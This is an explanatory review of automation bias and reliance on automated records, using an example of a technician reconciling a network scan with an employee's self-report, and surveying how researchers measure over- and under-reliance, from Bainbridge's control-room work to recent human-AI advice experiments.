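# Automation bias in review work: when people accept automated records and when they prefer human-supplied ones

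## Two records that disagree: the problem and its vocabulary

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight, relative to other available information, than its reliability warrants. Engineers and psychologists first worried about it in cockpits and control rooms, where people watched automatic systems and stepped in when something went wrong. The same problem now arises wherever people check what software has produced, such as when a clerk reviews figures that a program took from an invoice. People also make the opposite mistake and reject machine output that is correct.

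Suppose a company keeps an inventory of its laptops. A network scan lists one laptop as running an outdated operating system, but the employee who uses it has filled in a form saying that she updated it. The inventory has room for only one of these entries, so a technician must decide which to use. He can keep the scan's entry, replace it with the form's, or check the laptop himself, either remotely or at the employee's desk. Wrongly listing the laptop as current leaves a known security hole open, while wrongly listing it as outdated means somebody spends an afternoon on an unnecessary update.

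The scan's entry is an *automated record*, meaning a value, label, score or recommendation that comes from software, whether a simple scan or a language model. The form is a *human-supplied record*, the same kind of information but entered, reported or judged by a person. The technician's job is a *review task*, in which someone accepts, corrects or rejects an existing record or recommendation. He *overrides* the scan if he rejects or replaces its entry. The walk to the employee's desk is his *verification cost*, the time and effort needed to check whether a record is right.

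The laptop is an easy case in one respect, because anyone can open the settings page and see which version it runs. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) point out in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about fifty papers, that most if not all studies of reliance assume that somebody knows the right answer and that the machine's output is either fully right or fully wrong. But a language model's summary can be right in four sentences and wrong in the fifth, and some questions have no authoritative source to check.

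### Three situations that look alike

The technician is choosing between a machine's record and another person's. He has never seen this laptop and has no opinion of his own about it, so his choice depends on how his opinion of scanners compares with his opinion of employees' forms.

Suppose instead that he installed the update himself last week, and the scan now lists the laptop as outdated. The machine's record now conflicts with the reviewer's own judgement, so his confidence in himself matters. Passi and colleagues define two errors with this kind of situation in mind. Under-reliance happens when users ignore correct outputs because they overestimate their own performance or underestimate the system's. Overreliance happens when they accept incorrect outputs because they underestimate their own performance or overestimate the system's. A technician's estimate of his own performance matters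 little when he is choosing between a scan and a stranger's form.

Or suppose that nobody filled in a form and the technician remembers nothing about the laptop. His only record is the scan, which lists the laptop as current. With no conflict to alert him, he has to decide whether to check it at all.

Discussions of automation bias often shift between these situations, but applying a finding from one to another requires an argument. People who stick to their own first guess against a machine's advice may be confident in themselves without particularly disliking machines. They might well side with the machine if the other guess came from a stranger. The situations also call for different remedies. Showing the technician the dates of both records helps him when a scan and a form conflict, but not when he has no reason to stop and check a laptop.

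### Errors and tendencies

A *commission error* is acting on an automated record that is wrong, as when a scan confuses two machines and the technician orders a reinstallation on a laptop that was already current. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when the scan lists an outdated laptop as current and the technician never opens it. Both terms describe single events, and a reviewer can make either error without being at fault. If a scanner is right about 99 laptops in 100 and the technician has nothing else to go on, he does well to follow it every time, even though he will be wrong about one laptop in the hundred.

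*Automation bias* means giving an automated record more weight than the evidence supports. The technician shows it if he keeps the scan's entry even though the employee attached a dated photograph of her version screen and he knows that this scanner often mixes up the laptops on her floor. *Complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the harm a failure could do warrant. He is complacent if he has stopped opening laptops altogether while the scanner gets one in twenty wrong and a missed error could let an intruder in. This is true even if he makes no errors for months.

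Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) is a review that tries to explain both with one model of attention. It reports that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A technician who works through scan results while answering the support line is in that position.

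*Algorithm aversion* means giving an automated record less weight than its reliability warrants, or less than an equally accurate human one. The technician trusts the employee's form over the scan because a scanner error embarrassed him last month, although the forms are wrong more often than the scans. *Algorithm appreciation* means giving advice more weight when it is attributed to an algorithm than when it is attributed to a person. The technician acts on "this laptop is outdated" when the ticket names the scanner as the source, but not when it names a colleague.

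Algorithm appreciation is easy to confuse with automation bias. A person shows automation bias when he gives an automated record more weight than it deserves, and algorithm appreciation when he gives advice more weight because it comes from a machine rather than a person. Suppose the technician is estimating how many laptops on a floor are outdated, and the advice he gets is good enough that it should move him nine tenths of the way from his first guess to the advised figure. He moves six tenths of the way when he thinks the advice comes from the scanner and four tenths when he thinks it comes from a colleague. He shows algorithm appreciation but not automation bias, because he still gives the scanner too little weight.

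*Calibrated reliance* is accepting records when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong, as far as the available information allows. The technician keeps the scan's entry when the scan is recent and clearly belongs to this laptop, prefers the form when the scan is older than the update, and opens the laptop when he cannot tell. Passi and colleagues call this *appropriate reliance*. Microsoft's researchers kept the term in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025), which turned their findings into goals for designers. The 2024 synthesis gives a short definition, that users accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones, but omits the clause about available information. That clause matters when grading reviewers, because nobody can always tell from a desk which outputs are correct.

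### Why neither record is the truth

Treating the scan as a measurement and the form as hearsay will sometimes mislead the technician, as will treating the form as first-hand knowledge and the scan as guesswork.

A scan records a device's state at one moment. *CMDB vs Vulnerability Scanner*, a blog post by the software vendor Lansweeper, describes a server that a company sets up on Monday. The scanner discovers it on Tuesday, somebody renames it on Wednesday and patches it on Thursday, and the company's central inventory is updated on Friday. If the scan of our laptop ran on Tuesday and the employee updated it on Wednesday, both records were true when they were made, and the technician only needs to compare their dates.

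Scans can also describe the wrong machine. A scanner reaches a laptop through its network address, but on many office networks that address is temporary and later passes to another device. The scanner looks up the name for an address in a directory, the DNS server. According to Secureworks' *Duplicate Assets*, the documentation for one such scanner, the software takes the first name the server returns and creates a record with that name and address, whether or not the pair is currently accurate. If the directory still holds an old entry, the name of our employee's laptop can end up on somebody else's outdated machine. Scans can also produce duplicate records. According to runZero's *Why are there so many identical or nonexistent assets in my inventory?*, a support page for a competing product, this happens most often because a company scans the same devices from several sites. A technician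 can learn from these explanations what to look for, but he has to check his own network to find out how often his scanner goes wrong.

Employees often do not know what their computers are doing. In *Out of the Loop*, Wash, Rader and colleagues (2014) interviewed and surveyed 37 graduate students who brought in their Windows 7 laptops, and compared their answers with the update settings and logs on the machines. Of the 37, 28 misunderstood something about what was happening on their computer, and over half could not get it to do what they intended.

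The update process helps to explain this. By default, Windows 7 downloaded updates automatically, scheduled them for three in the morning, and asked for a restart if one was necessary. The user could postpone the restart by ten minutes, an hour or four hours, and many updates are incomplete until it happens. An employee who saw the message and postponed the restart can honestly report an update that has not finished. Users can also make the opposite mistake, since many of the laptops were more secure than their owners intended. The study is small and old, and the students had no formal training in computer administration, so its proportions are weak evidence about office staff in 2026. It does show that an honest report and a log can disagree about the fact shown on our technician's screen.

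*Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) reports similar results from a larger field study, in which researchers measured 122 people's security behaviour directly for six weeks and also asked them about it. The answers correlated with the measurements for only a relatively small number of behaviours. These were mostly tasks that require a specific, regular action from the user, which an update that installs itself overnight does not.

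A human-supplied record may also have a machine behind it. Perhaps all the employee knows about her operating system is a line on her screen saying that the device is up to date, and she copied that line into the form. The technician is then comparing the output of two programs, one of which reached him through a person. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on the control rooms of process plants, noticed the same thing in operators' logs. Managers required a log to keep the operator attentive, but she remarked that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Scans also depend on people, such as the administrator who never deleted the old directory entry. The technician should choose between the records by how likely each is to be right, and the labels "human" and "machine" are only a rough guide to that.

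### Where the question came from

Bainbridge's paper is the usual starting point. It concerns the operator who remains after engineers have automated a plant, and who must watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Bainbridge saw an irony in installing a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asking the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. A computer can take more dimensions into account than a person can, and faster, so the operator cannot follow its rules in real time and can only decide whether the result looks acceptable. She called the monitor's task impossible, and asked "which of the decisions is to be accepted?" if the company automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate.

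She was also pessimistic because experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Their skills also decay during that time, so they are least practised when they have to take over. She thought it would be a mistake to deliberately make the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

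Only some of this applies to the technician. He has minutes or hours where a plant operator may have seconds, and Bainbridge acknowledged that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. He can check any one laptop but not four thousand, and her point about long stretches in which nothing happens applies fully to his work at that scale.

The paper also describes people who refused to defer to automation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She linked this to the skill and status that operators lose when their work is reduced to monitoring. She also quoted a 1972 observation that people left most of the responsibility to a computer when their workload was light, but overrode it much more often when their workload was heavy. This seems to conflict with the later finding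 that complacency comes with a heavy workload, but both can be true, since a busy person may check the computer less and still override it more.

Parasuraman and Riley named these patterns in 1997, and most later work has kept their terms. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with the tasks that remain. Automation bias and complacency are both forms of misuse. Disuse is similar to algorithm aversion but broader, because people sometimes have a good reason to ignore a machine.

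According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers forget how rare the condition they want to detect is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 laptops are outdated, and a scanner flags 95 per cent of the outdated ones and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the rest. The technician receives 19 correct flags and 49 false ones. After a few weeks he stops opening flagged laptops. It is hard to say that he has misjudged the scanner, but he will now miss the 19 outdated laptops it correctly flags.

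Around the same time, the first experiments on automation bias put people in simulated cockpits, and research on both failings grew from there. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, starts from the premise that operators often both underuse automated aids and rely on them too much. Writers since then have disagreed about which failing is more common and which is more harmful. Some think reviewers defer too much to automated records, so that wrong scans tend to stand. Others think reviewers override too often and replace good automated records with worse human ones. A third view is that reviewers rely on machines about as much as effort and stakes justify, and that a technician who accepts most scans without opening the laptop is often using his time sensibly.

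## How reliance is measured, and against what standard

Whether the technician relies on his scanner too much or too little depends on how often it is right when something contradicts the scan, because only then does he have to choose what to believe. The scanner is right less often in those cases than it is overall. If it is right about 95 laptops in 100, he should have less than 95% confidence in a scan that something else contradicts.

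### How often the machine is right in a disagreement

Suppose the field has two possible values, "current" and "outdated". The scan is right with probability a and the employee's form with probability h. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake in one record makes a mistake in the other neither more nor less likely. With only two values, the records disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The probability that the scan is right and the form wrong is a(1 − h), and the probability of the reverse is h(1 − a). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the probability that the scan is right, given that the records disagree:

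a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

With a = 0.95 and h = 0.90, this is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or 0.68. In an inventory of 1,000 laptops, the two records would disagree on about 140, with the scan right on about 95 of those and the form right on about 45. The figure is well below 0.95 because the form is also right on most of the laptops the scan gets right, and those never reach the technician as conflicts.

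The result is above one half whenever a is greater than h. A technician who knows nothing else about the records and minds both kinds of mistake equally should therefore accept the scan every time, and he will be wrong about 45 laptops. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion about advice from an AI. If the AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could detect, the person should always follow its advice when it is more accurate than they are, and never when it is less accurate. Choosing case by case is better only if something, such as the dates on the records, helps the person tell good entries from bad ones.

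The technician can always see which record lists the laptop as outdated, and this can matter a great deal. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 laptops are outdated, and that each source is equally accurate on outdated and current machines. The scan will list a laptop as outdated when the form lists it as current about 46 times, and will be right in about 2 of those cases. The opposite conflict will occur about 94 times, and the scan will be right in about 93. The overall figure of 0.68 averages these two very different rates. When outdated laptops are this rare, the technician should usually believe whichever record says "current", unless missing an outdated laptop is over 20 times as bad as a needless update.

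The two sources are often not independent, as when the employee copied her answer from a screen that drew on the same stale information as the scanner. In the table, both accuracies stay the same, but the number of shared mistakes rises from 5 to 30.

| Of 1,000 laptops | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both records right | 855 | 880 |
| Scan right, form wrong | 95 | 70 |
| Form right, scan wrong | 45 | 20 |
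| Both records wrong | 5 | 30 |

There are now 90 disagreements, and the scan is right in 70 of them, or 78 per cent. When the two records match, both are wrong for about one laptop in 30, up from one in 172, so agreement is less reassuring. If the forms repeated all 50 of the scanner's mistakes, the scan would be right in every disagreement, and a matching form would be almost useless as a check.

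People and language models seem to share mistakes. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave GPT-5-mini and panels of three to five people the same questions on general knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. The model was right on 68.9 per cent of them and the panels' majority answers on 49.9 per cent. If their errors were independent, the people would be right and the model wrong on about 15.5 per cent of the questions, but the reported figure was 8.9 per cent. Some of this gap comes from pooling easy and hard sets of questions, but the expected figure is still about 12 per cent when calculated set by set. A reviewer who is right half the time overall may therefore be right much less often on the cases the machine gets wrong, which are the ones the reviewer is employed to catch.

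### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Most measures of reliance come from experiments in which a person answers a question alone, sees the machine's answer, and then gives a final answer. When the first answer differs from the machine's, the reviewer is choosing between the machine's judgement and their own, so h is the reviewer's own accuracy.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures of reliance. The agreement fraction is the number of final decisions that match the system's, divided by all decisions. The switch fraction is the number of times the person changed their answer to match the system's, divided by the number of times the two first disagreed. Suppose one technician initially agrees with the scanner about 80 laptops in 100 and switches on 8 of the other 20. A colleague initially agrees about 60 and switches on 28 of the other 40. Both have an agreement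 fraction of 0.88, but their switch fractions are 0.40 and 0.70. The agreement fraction misses this difference because it includes cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred from those cases. The switch fraction excludes them, but it doesn't show whether either technician was right to switch.

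Numerical estimates allow a finer measure. *Weight of advice* is how far a person moves towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between it and his first estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the technician guesses that 40 laptops on a floor are outdated, the scanner's figure is 60, and he settles on 50. The weight is then 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and 1 means he adopted it.

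*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with pathologists, lists several faults of this measure. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. It can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A technician who sees the scanner's 60 and drops from 40 to 20 scores −1, and one who overshoots to 80 scores 2. Researchers often clip such scores to 0 or 1, which hides the reaction. Another version uses absolute distances, so it always stays within the range, but it loses the direction of the movement. In that version, the drop to 20 scores 0.33, the same as a small move towards the advice to about 47. Direction matters even more in tests of language models, where researchers may want to know whether an answer moved towards a particular false claim.

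A weight of advice is also hard to interpret without knowing what the weight should have been. According to Rosbach and colleagues, earlier work treats 0.5 as rational for independent, well-intentioned advice, and finds that people move only about 0.3 of the way toward the advice on average. But 0.5 is best only if the first estimate and the advice are equally accurate. For two independent estimates without systematic error, the best weight on the advice is the variance of the first estimate divided by the sum of both variances. If the technician's errors are typically three times as large as the scanner's, their variance is nine times as large, and the best weight on the scanner is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. A technician who splits the difference therefore gives the scanner far too little weight.

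### Error rates and abandoned right answers

The commission error rate is the share of wrong automated records that the reviewer acted on. The omission error rate is the share of problems missed by the system that the reviewer also missed. If the scanner wrongly lists 40 laptops as outdated and the technician orders reinstallations on 24 of them, his commission error rate is 0.60. If the scanner also fails to flag 10 outdated laptops and he overlooks 8 of them, his omission error rate is 0.80.

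Neither rate accounts for what the technician could have known. A technician who sensibly follows a reliable scanner because he has no other evidence will have a commission error rate of 100 per cent. To blame the scanner for the 8 overlooked laptops, we would also need to know how many the technician would have overlooked without it.

A more direct measure of harm is the *negative consultation*, in which a person changes a correct first answer to the machine's wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues used this measure with 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images and repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for one kind of DNA test. Participants moved across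 the threshold to the AI's side in 67 of the 560 assisted assessments. Of these moves, 38 were negative consultations and 29 corrected a mistake.

The researchers divide 38 negative consultations by 560 assessments and report an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. But a negative consultation is possible only when the first answer is right and the AI is wrong, and many of the 560 assessments did not meet that condition. The rate among those that did must be higher. Of the 67 moves across the threshold, 57 per cent were harmful, which suggests that the AI made answers worse, yet participants' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had its help. The two results can differ because counting moves leaves out improvements that do not cross the threshold.

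Counting negative consultations also leaves out how large the errors were. Participants had ten seconds per image for half of the task and no time limit for the other half. They made 19 negative consultations in each half, but their estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. No group repeated the task without the AI. People often give different estimates when they look at an image twice, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway.

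### The two reliance ratios

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that use only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right.

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where he was wrong and the AI was right. If there are 20 such cases and he switches in 14, it is 0.70.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which he kept his answer, out of those where he was right and the AI was wrong. If there are 10 such cases and he holds firm in 4, it is 0.40.

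This person ends up right in 18 of the 30 disagreements, but would have been right in 20 by always following the AI. He switches in 70 per cent of the cases where he should and 60 per cent of those where he should not, so he barely distinguishes good advice from bad. Counting his errors would not reveal this, because he makes six errors by resisting good advice and six by accepting bad advice, which looks balanced.

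Reporting both ratios matters because a design change can move them in opposite directions, and a single average score could hide both effects. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance, meaning people accepted more good advice, compared with explanations that only listed the features behind the AI's answer. They also lowered relative self-reliance, meaning people accepted more bad advice, compared with giving no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range for the first effect from almost nothing to about 33 per cent.

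In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent). The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

The effect of a pair of ratios on accuracy depends on how often each kind of disagreement arises. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula that combines the ratios with the accuracies of the person and the AI. The final answer is right if both were right, if only the person was right and held firm, or if only the AI was right and the person switched. In our example, the AI is right 95 per cent of the time and the reviewer 90 per cent, and the ratios are 0.70 for switching and 0.40 for holding firm. The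 three probabilities are then 0.855, 0.018 and 0.0665, which add up to an accuracy of about 94 per cent. This is better than the reviewer's own 90 per cent, but accepting every automated record would give 95 per cent. According to the paper, a general tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can harm them when the person is more accurate.

The ratios leave out every case in which the person and the machine start with the same answer. A reviewer could score 1.00 on both and still approve every mistake he shares with the machine, which would be 30 laptops in a thousand in the right-hand column of the table. The ratios also require the person to answer before seeing the machine's answer, but a clerk checking an invoice usually sees the program's figure before forming an opinion. Making him commit to an answer first changes his task and may make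 him think harder than he normally would.

### Planted errors and signal detection

An organisation can use planted errors to measure its reviewers without asking for their first answers. It puts records it knows are wrong into the review queue, among records it has verified, and counts how often a reviewer flags each kind. Flagging a wrong record is a hit, and flagging a right one is a false alarm.

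Suppose one reviewer flags 60 per cent of the wrong records and 10 per cent of the right ones, while another flags 30 per cent and 2 per cent. The first catches twice as many errors and seems the better reviewer, but she also objects to five times as many good records. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong records from right ones from his or her readiness to object. It treats each record as giving the reviewer some impression of wrongness, which varies from record to record along a bell curve. Wrong records give a stronger impression on average, and the reviewer objects when the impression passes some threshold. The ability to discriminate, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. The formula is

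d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the first reviewer this is 0.25 − (−1.28), and for the second it is −0.52 − (−2.05). Both come to about 1.53, so the two discriminate equally well. They differ in their threshold, which we can measure as minus the average of the two z values. It is 0.51 for the first and 1.29 for the second, who needs a much stronger impression before he objects.

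Which threshold is better depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Among 1,000 records of which 50 are wrong, the first reviewer misses 20 errors and raises 95 false alarms. The second misses 35 and raises 19. The first reviewer misses 15 fewer errors but raises 76 more false alarms, so she is the better choice if a miss does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm. Training the second reviewer to spot errors would be the wrong remedy if he flags few records only because he has learned that his manager dislikes objections.

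A reviewer's threshold should also depend on the machine's output. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person working with an automatic classifier should use two thresholds, one for cases it flags and another for cases it does not. The technician should need less evidence to call a laptop outdated when the scanner has flagged it. The scan should therefore influence him, and he shows automation bias only if his threshold moves further than the scanner's reliability warrants.

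These calculations need a reasonable number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches all of 10, the hit rate is 1 and d′ is infinite. A common correction adds half a case to the hits and one to the total, which makes the rate 10.5/11, or 0.95. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction for a different task, distinguishing AI teammates from human ones. The planted errors must also resemble natural ones, because a reviewer who catches every misspelt operating system may still miss a plausible version number recorded for the wrong laptop.

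### The wrong amount of reliance and the wrong cases

The usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting right records and rejecting wrong ones, can lead to contradictory conclusions. A person who does better with an AI than he would alone, but worse than the AI alone, seems to rely on it too little. Yet most of the errors in the same experiment may come from accepting bad advice, which suggests he relies on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from whether he follows it in the right cases.

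One approach defines the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. It then compares the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, knows how reliable the person and the AI are in each kind of case, and follows whichever has the better expected result.

The 140 disputed laptops can illustrate this if the form stands in for the technician's own first answer. Suppose the scan is recent in 100 of the disputes and right in 90 of those, but older than the form in the other 40 and right in only 5. Someone who ignores the dates does best by always siding with the scan, and gets 95 laptops right. Guo and colleagues call this score the rational baseline. Someone who follows the scan when it is recent and the form otherwise gets 90 + 35, or 125, right, which is the rational benchmark. Using the dates therefore gets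 up to 30 more laptops right.

Suppose the technician accepts all 140 scans and gets 95 right. That is the best possible score for someone who accepts every scan, so his whole shortfall comes from accepting too many, which is called *reliance loss*. A colleague accepts 100 scans, the ideal number, but chooses 80 recent ones and 20 old ones. She can expect to get 94 right. Her shortfall comes entirely from accepting the wrong scans, which is called *discrimination loss*. Showing her the dates might help, but telling her to change how much she trusts the scanner would not.

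Guo and colleagues express both losses as a share of the payoff at stake, here 30 laptops. This keeps trivial deviations from looking serious. For example, if both sources were no better than guessing, any level of reliance would produce equally bad results, and it would be pointless to say that someone relied too much.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered multiple-choice questions from the law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo's team confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow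 it.

In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown a person and an AI together outperforming the AI alone. In the third, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and they made better use of the AI when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no.

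The method's weak point is its benchmark. When every case is unique, as with written reviews, researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. Guo and colleagues' main calculations treat the observed outcomes as if the ideal decision-maker could have foreseen them, which makes the benchmark too high and can exaggerate the loss from poor discrimination. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which makes the benchmark too low instead, and report that their conclusions held.

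### What researchers measure, and what people say

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments from 2020 to 2025 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which does not show how a person used the advice. Thirteen measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance, so the literature is better equipped to find too much deference than too little. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Eight reported agreement fractions, eight reported switch fractions, and one used weight of advice. (The review's appendix prints that last formula upside down, so that our 0.5 would come out as 2.)

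Two experiments can also report different amounts of over-reliance from identical behaviour because they define it differently. Suppose the technician starts with the same wrong answer as the scanner and keeps it. Ten of the experiments follow a traditional definition that counts this as over-reliance. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, who exclude it because the scanner changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis excluded work that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so their counts describe the more careful studies in the field. Even among these, 20 of the 22 experiments used people without expertise in the task.

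Many researchers also ask people how much they trust a system, which is much easier than observing what they do with it. Trust and reliance are separate, because a person may follow an adviser he distrusts if he has no better option, or reject a particular recommendation from one he trusts. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words behind the AI's answer for one group but not for the other. The groups reported almost the same trust, 4.40 out of 7 with highlighting and 4.45 without it, but relative AI reliance was 39 per cent with highlighting and 30 per cent without it, a difference that a questionnaire alone would have missed.

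People's stated reliance on AI only partly predicts their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied on the AI more did follow its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425), but their statements accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed it. Stated distrust can also mislead, as it did among teachers whose behaviour did not match the distrust they reported. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge financial advice from AI, reports that trust was the strongest correlate of participants' intention to rely on the advice. Trust and intention were both self-reported, so the result is not evidence that anyone would have acted on the advice.

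### Error rates in the laboratory

Behavioural measures can also mislead if the machine errs much more often in an experiment than in use. The AI in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was 86 per cent accurate, but they chose the 16 hotel reviews so that it misjudged exactly half. They did this because an ordinary selection would have shown each participant only about two wrong answers, too few to measure whether people resist them.

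The selection of reviews affects whether participants should trust the AI over their own judgement. Without highlighting, participants were right on about 55.5 per cent of the reviews on their own. If errors were independent, an AI that is right half the time would be right in about 44 per cent of disagreements, so participants should prefer their own judgement. An AI that is right 86 per cent of the time would be right in about 83 per cent of disagreements. Participants mostly kept their own answers and got 54 per cent right, slightly more than the AI did on the same reviews. If they did the same with an ordinary selection of reviews, they would get about 65 per cent right, compared with 86 per cent for the AI alone.

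People might not keep the same habits when errors are rare, though. Those who keep noticing mistakes have a reason to stay alert, while Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring a system that had worked acceptably for a long time. An experiment full of errors may therefore overestimate how many a reviewer would catch at work. Recalculating the accuracies for a realistic error rate, as above, does not correct for this, because researchers cannot calculate how attentive a person would have been if errors had been rare. The measures so far also leave out the time and effort of checking, which determine how much attention a rare error deserves.

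Planted errors involve the same trade-off. A company that plants mistakes in a tenth of its records will soon have precise figures, but its reviewers will have learned to expect mistakes. If it plants them in one record in a hundred, a clerk who reviews 200 records a day will need five working weeks to see 50 of them.

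## The view that reviewers defer too much to automated records

Much of the case that reviewers defer too much rests on experiments in which people followed a machine even though they had the information to reach the right answer. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues showed pilots in a simulator the signs of an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75 per cent of the pilots with the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with a paper checklist.

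The sample was small, so different decisions by a few pilots would have changed both percentages a lot. Some pilots without automation also chose the wrong engine, so the automated checklist can account only for the difference between the groups.

### Reliable gauges beside an unreliable aid

A later experiment gave people a much clearer reason to doubt the computer. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in detail.

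Each student completed eight flights of a little over eight minutes. The most demanding task was to keep a circle on a moving target with a joystick. Meanwhile, the students watched gauges and a map, and had to press a particular button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events. Half the students also had an aid that announced events and gave instructions, but it missed six events and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

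The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always accurate. Afterwards all 40 remembered that the instruments were accurate, although three said that the aid was fully reliable too. Whenever the aid and an instrument disagreed, the students could rely on the instrument, whereas a technician whose scan and form disagree can seldom be sure which to believe.

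Students with the aid still followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, or 65 per cent. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18, so the events were easy enough to notice for people who knew that nothing would alert them.

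These students underestimated the aid's reliability. It was 94 per cent reliable, both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, but on average they put each figure at about 82 per cent. They often followed the aid when it contradicted a gauge they knew to be accurate, even though they believed the aid was wrong nearly one time in five.

The setting probably made errors more likely than at a desk. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student busy with the joystick could miss an event by looking away briefly, whereas a clerk can look at an invoice for as long as she likes. The students also had little to lose from a mistake. But Mosier, Skitka and Heers found both omission and commission errors among professionals too, in a 1998 study of pilots who flew aircraft with electronic displays. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the experienced pilots were more prone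 to omission errors than the inexperienced ones.

### Why people might follow a machine against better evidence

Mosier and colleagues explain automation bias as a mental shortcut. They define it as errors that result from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People avoid mental effort when they can, and reading one message takes less effort than comparing several gauges. This explanation fits the students well, since people can take a shortcut to save work even if they have a fairly low opinion of it.

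Other researchers think people defer mainly because they trust the machine too much, believing it is more capable than they or a colleague would be. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in early work by Skitka's group, such beliefs strongly predicted whether people would follow a computer against information directly in front of them. In later work the link was fairly weak, and the researchers argued that attention and effort matter more when the contrary information is harder to obtain. The two explanations may therefore apply to different situations.

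Jovchevski and colleagues build on this by distinguishing two kinds of automation bias. In *weak* automation bias, a person follows the machine without consulting evidence that contradicts it. In *strong* automation bias, the person knows about the evidence and follows the machine anyway. A technician who never opens the employee's form shows the weak kind. He shows the strong kind if he reads the form, sees her dated photograph of the version screen, and keeps the scan's entry because he assumes that scanners are more reliable. Displaying the form beside the scan could correct the weak kind but would do little for the strong kind.

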